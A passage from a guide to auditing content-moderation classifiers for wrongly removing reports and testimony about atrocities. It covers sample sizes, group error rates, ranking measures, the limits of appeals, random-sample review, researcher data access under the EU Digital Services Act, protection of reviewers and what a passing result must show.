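If *p* is the expected error rate and *E* is the acceptable margin of error, the number of reports needed for 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For a rate of about 20% and a margin of 4 percentage points, an auditor needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0016, or about 385 reports. With only 50 reports, the margin would be 11 points. A 4-point margin for both Arabic and English requires about 385 reports in each language.

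An audit that finds no errors in 300 reports is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1%. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of reports has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 in a row. On the invented platform, a 1% rate would mean 50 wrongly flagged reports.

Both calculations assume that the reports are independent. Posts about one massacre repeat the same names and phrases, so 400 of them provide less evidence than 400 posts about 100 massacres.

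### Running the test

Auditors should run the system with the threshold, length limits and language settings it uses in practice. If the platform lowers its thresholds during wars, as Meta did in 2023, auditors should test the lower thresholds too. If a human reviewer makes the final decision, the audit has to include reviewers, because they also make mistakes.

These are invented results for 400 reports:

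| Kind of report | Reports | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English news | 200 | 16 | 8% | 5–13% |
| English testimony | 100 | 24 | 24% | 17–33% |
| Arabic news | 60 | 21 | 35% | 24–48% |
| Arabic testimony | 40 | 19 | 48% | 33–63% |

The overall rate is 20%, partly because half of the sample is English news. If the four kinds of report were equally common on the platform, the rate would be 29%. Auditors should therefore publish the rate for each group and weight any overall figure by how common each kind of report is on the platform. They should also treat a single surprising group with caution, because with 20 groups, on average one of the 95% ranges will miss the true rate by chance.

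The next step is to repeat the calculation at other thresholds, for endorsements and denials as well as reports. If a higher threshold stops flagging many reports and misses few endorsements, the platform can fix much of the problem without retraining. The Twitter study found no such threshold for hate speech in general. In every language, the models it tested either flagged many harmless tweets or missed much of the hate. They were better at ranking, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. The study therefore recommends using the scores to choose which posts people review.

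Auditors then read the wrongly flagged reports and change one thing at a time. They can replace "massacred" with "killed", remove a quotation or add the name of a newspaper, and see whether the classifier's decision changes. This shows whether the error comes from trigger words or from how the classifier handles quotations, which need different remedies.

Auditors need to be able to repeat the whole test because systems change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025. It also says that nudity on Instagram appeared to increase after the company changed how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples. A fixed set of labelled reports helps auditors tell a change in the classifier from a change in the people who check it. Auditors should keep part of the set secret so that developers don't train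 on it, and they should add new reports as new wars begin.

### Measuring the ranking

Unlike the results so far, BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative"), the measure from Borkan and colleagues mentioned in the section on television news, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of pairs in which a harmless item in a sensitive subgroup scores lower than a harmful item outside it.

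Suppose four atrocity reports score 0.15, 0.30, 0.62 and 0.70, and three insults on other subjects score 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. The insult correctly scores higher than the report in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the measure is 0.83. Both mistakes involve the insult that scored 0.55, and any threshold low enough to catch it also flags the reports that scored 0.62 and 0.70.

A second measure compares harmless and harmful items within the subgroup. If three endorsements of massacres score 0.72, 0.85 and 0.97, all above the reports, this measure is a perfect 1. The classifier separates reports from endorsements, but it scores everything about massacres too high. Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in the original version of Perspective. For sentences containing "homosexual", the measure within the subgroup was 0.98, but the measure comparing harmless sentences containing the word with toxic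 sentences without it was only 0.43. A later version raised the second figure to 0.91.

Their third measure compares harmful items in the subgroup with harmless items outside it. A low value would show that calm denials of massacres score below ordinary posts about other subjects.

The 0.91 came from simple template sentences. Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments, where the newer version improved mainly on those under 100 characters. Longer comments had shown less bias to begin with. An auditor who tests only short, invented sentences could easily miss errors on a survivor's ten-page statement. Auditors also need the error rates at the working threshold, because the ranking measures don't show which threshold to use.

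### Why appeals understate the error

Suppose the platform removes all 1,000 reports that the invented classifier wrongly flagged, users appeal 50 of the removals, and 30 of those appeals succeed. Counting only successful appeals gives an error rate of 0.6% (30 of 5,000 reports), when the true rate is 20% (1,000 of 5,000).

Appeals can also make a platform look worse than it is. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies in the EU overturned 52% of the platform decisions in the disputes they resolved. People choose which disputes to bring, so this doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong.

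Meta has a system that looks for wrongful removals without waiting for an appeal, but it reviews the posts with the greatest risk of harm first, so its results aren't a random sample either. The system also needs enough reviewers, and the Oversight Board found that fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers were working on the system's queue in mid-2022.

Reviewing a random sample avoids these problems if the sample includes both removed and retained posts. Meta's *Precision* describes sampling removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. Auditors can use that method to estimate how many removed posts were atrocity reports, but not how many reports stayed online.

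On the invented platform, reviewers could check 1,000 of the 10,985 removed posts and 20,000 of the 989,015 retained ones, without knowing which were which. They would expect to find about 91 atrocity reports among the removed posts and 81 among the retained ones. Scaling these numbers up gives

- removed reports: 91 × 10,985 / 1,000 ≈ 1,000
- retained reports: 81 × 989,015 / 20,000 ≈ 4,005

The estimated error rate is 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,005), or 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 16% to 25%. Checking 21,000 posts takes a lot of work. Reviewers can reduce it by sampling a larger share of the posts that come from news accounts or have place names in the caption, as long as they weight each post by the number of posts it represents.

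The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta for similar checks. The Times of Israel's *Oversight board urges Meta to learn how not to flag anti-hate posts* describes the Board's request that Meta check how often it wrongly removes posts that oppose hate or educate people about it.

### What outsiders can test

Anyone can run an open model on a collection of reports, and auditors can test a commercial service by sending it texts, as earlier studies have done. Social media platforms are harder to test. Uploading reports from new accounts, as the BBC did with footage from Ukraine, doesn't show how the platform would treat a museum's posts. Uploading endorsements would also mean publishing praise for massacres, so auditors should do that only in a private test environment, with the platform's agreement.

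A less intrusive method is to save public posts as they appear and check later which have gone. The Twitter study collected tweets ten minutes after people posted them, labelled a sample and looked them up again five months later. By then 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, but Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6%, and users could have deleted some of the others themselves. The same method would work for atrocity reports, but it requires large-scale access to posts. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later.

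The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish moderation reports twice a year, including the accuracy of their automated systems in each official EU language. In the first reports to use the EU's common format, only four of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied gave results by language, and X covered seven of the 24 languages. The rules don't require separate results for news or testimony, so even a complete report wouldn't show the error rate on reporting about atrocities.

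Platforms also send records of individual decisions to a public database. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but the records don't include the posts, so nobody can identify the wrongly removed reports from them.

Companies must also publish risk assessments and independent audits every year. Scott and Jahangir point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that these documents measure companies against the risks listed in the law and don't show whether users are safe. To check for this error, an auditor would still need the posts and the decisions made about them.

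Researchers can apply for internal data under Article 40 of the Act, which could allow the random review described above, but the first applications have been slow. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that applied on the day the EU's portal opened, October 28, 2025, and was rejected in February. Its application failed on five of seven points, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests. In May 2026, a Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests but that none had yet obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026).

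The same rules may eventually help people who audit chatbots. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act.

### Protecting witnesses and reviewers

Reviewers who label hundreds of atrocity reports spend days reading about murder and rape. Auditors can warn them about each item, blur images, keep the sound off, limit working hours and let them skip items without giving a reason. *HateBuffer* (2025) is about altering hateful text to protect moderators' well-being. Someone still has to see the original when the label depends on the exact wording, but not every reviewer does.

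Auditors should pay survivors who work on the definition and should not require them to label accounts of their own persecution. People who gave testimony to a court or an archive may not have agreed to its use in testing software, so auditors must get their permission or use material that is already public. Auditors should process confidential testimony only on computers they control and should not publish it in a test set.

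### What a passing result must show

A classifier that never flags anything passes any test made up only of atrocity reports. Here are invented results for four classifiers, each at its working threshold:

| Classifier | Reports flagged | Endorsements caught | Calm denials caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never flags anything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags violent words | 70% | 75% | 5% |
| Exempts anything that looks like reporting | 2% | 55% | 5% |
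| Judges stance and checks known facts | 2% | 90% | 60% |

Only the fourth does well on both reports and endorsements. It still misses 40% of the denials, so a platform that bans denial would need another way to find them.

How many errors to accept is a moral question as well as a technical one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing a measure of accuracy also means choosing which errors matter and who bears the risk. Wrongly putting a warning screen over a report does less damage than wrongly deleting it, so the error limit for deletions should be stricter. Auditors should set the limits before they see the results, ideally with people who document atrocities and people threatened by posts that endorse them.

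For example, auditors might require 95% confidence that the system removes fewer than 5% of atrocity reports and catches more than 85% of endorsements, at the same threshold. In a test with 385 of each, the system could remove no more than 10 reports. Catching 90% of the endorsements would be enough, because the 95% confidence interval would start at about 87%. But if only 20 of the reports were in Arabic, 6 of the 10 mistakes could be among them, an error rate of 30%. The 5% limit therefore has to apply separately to each language and group of victims, with enough reports from each to test it.
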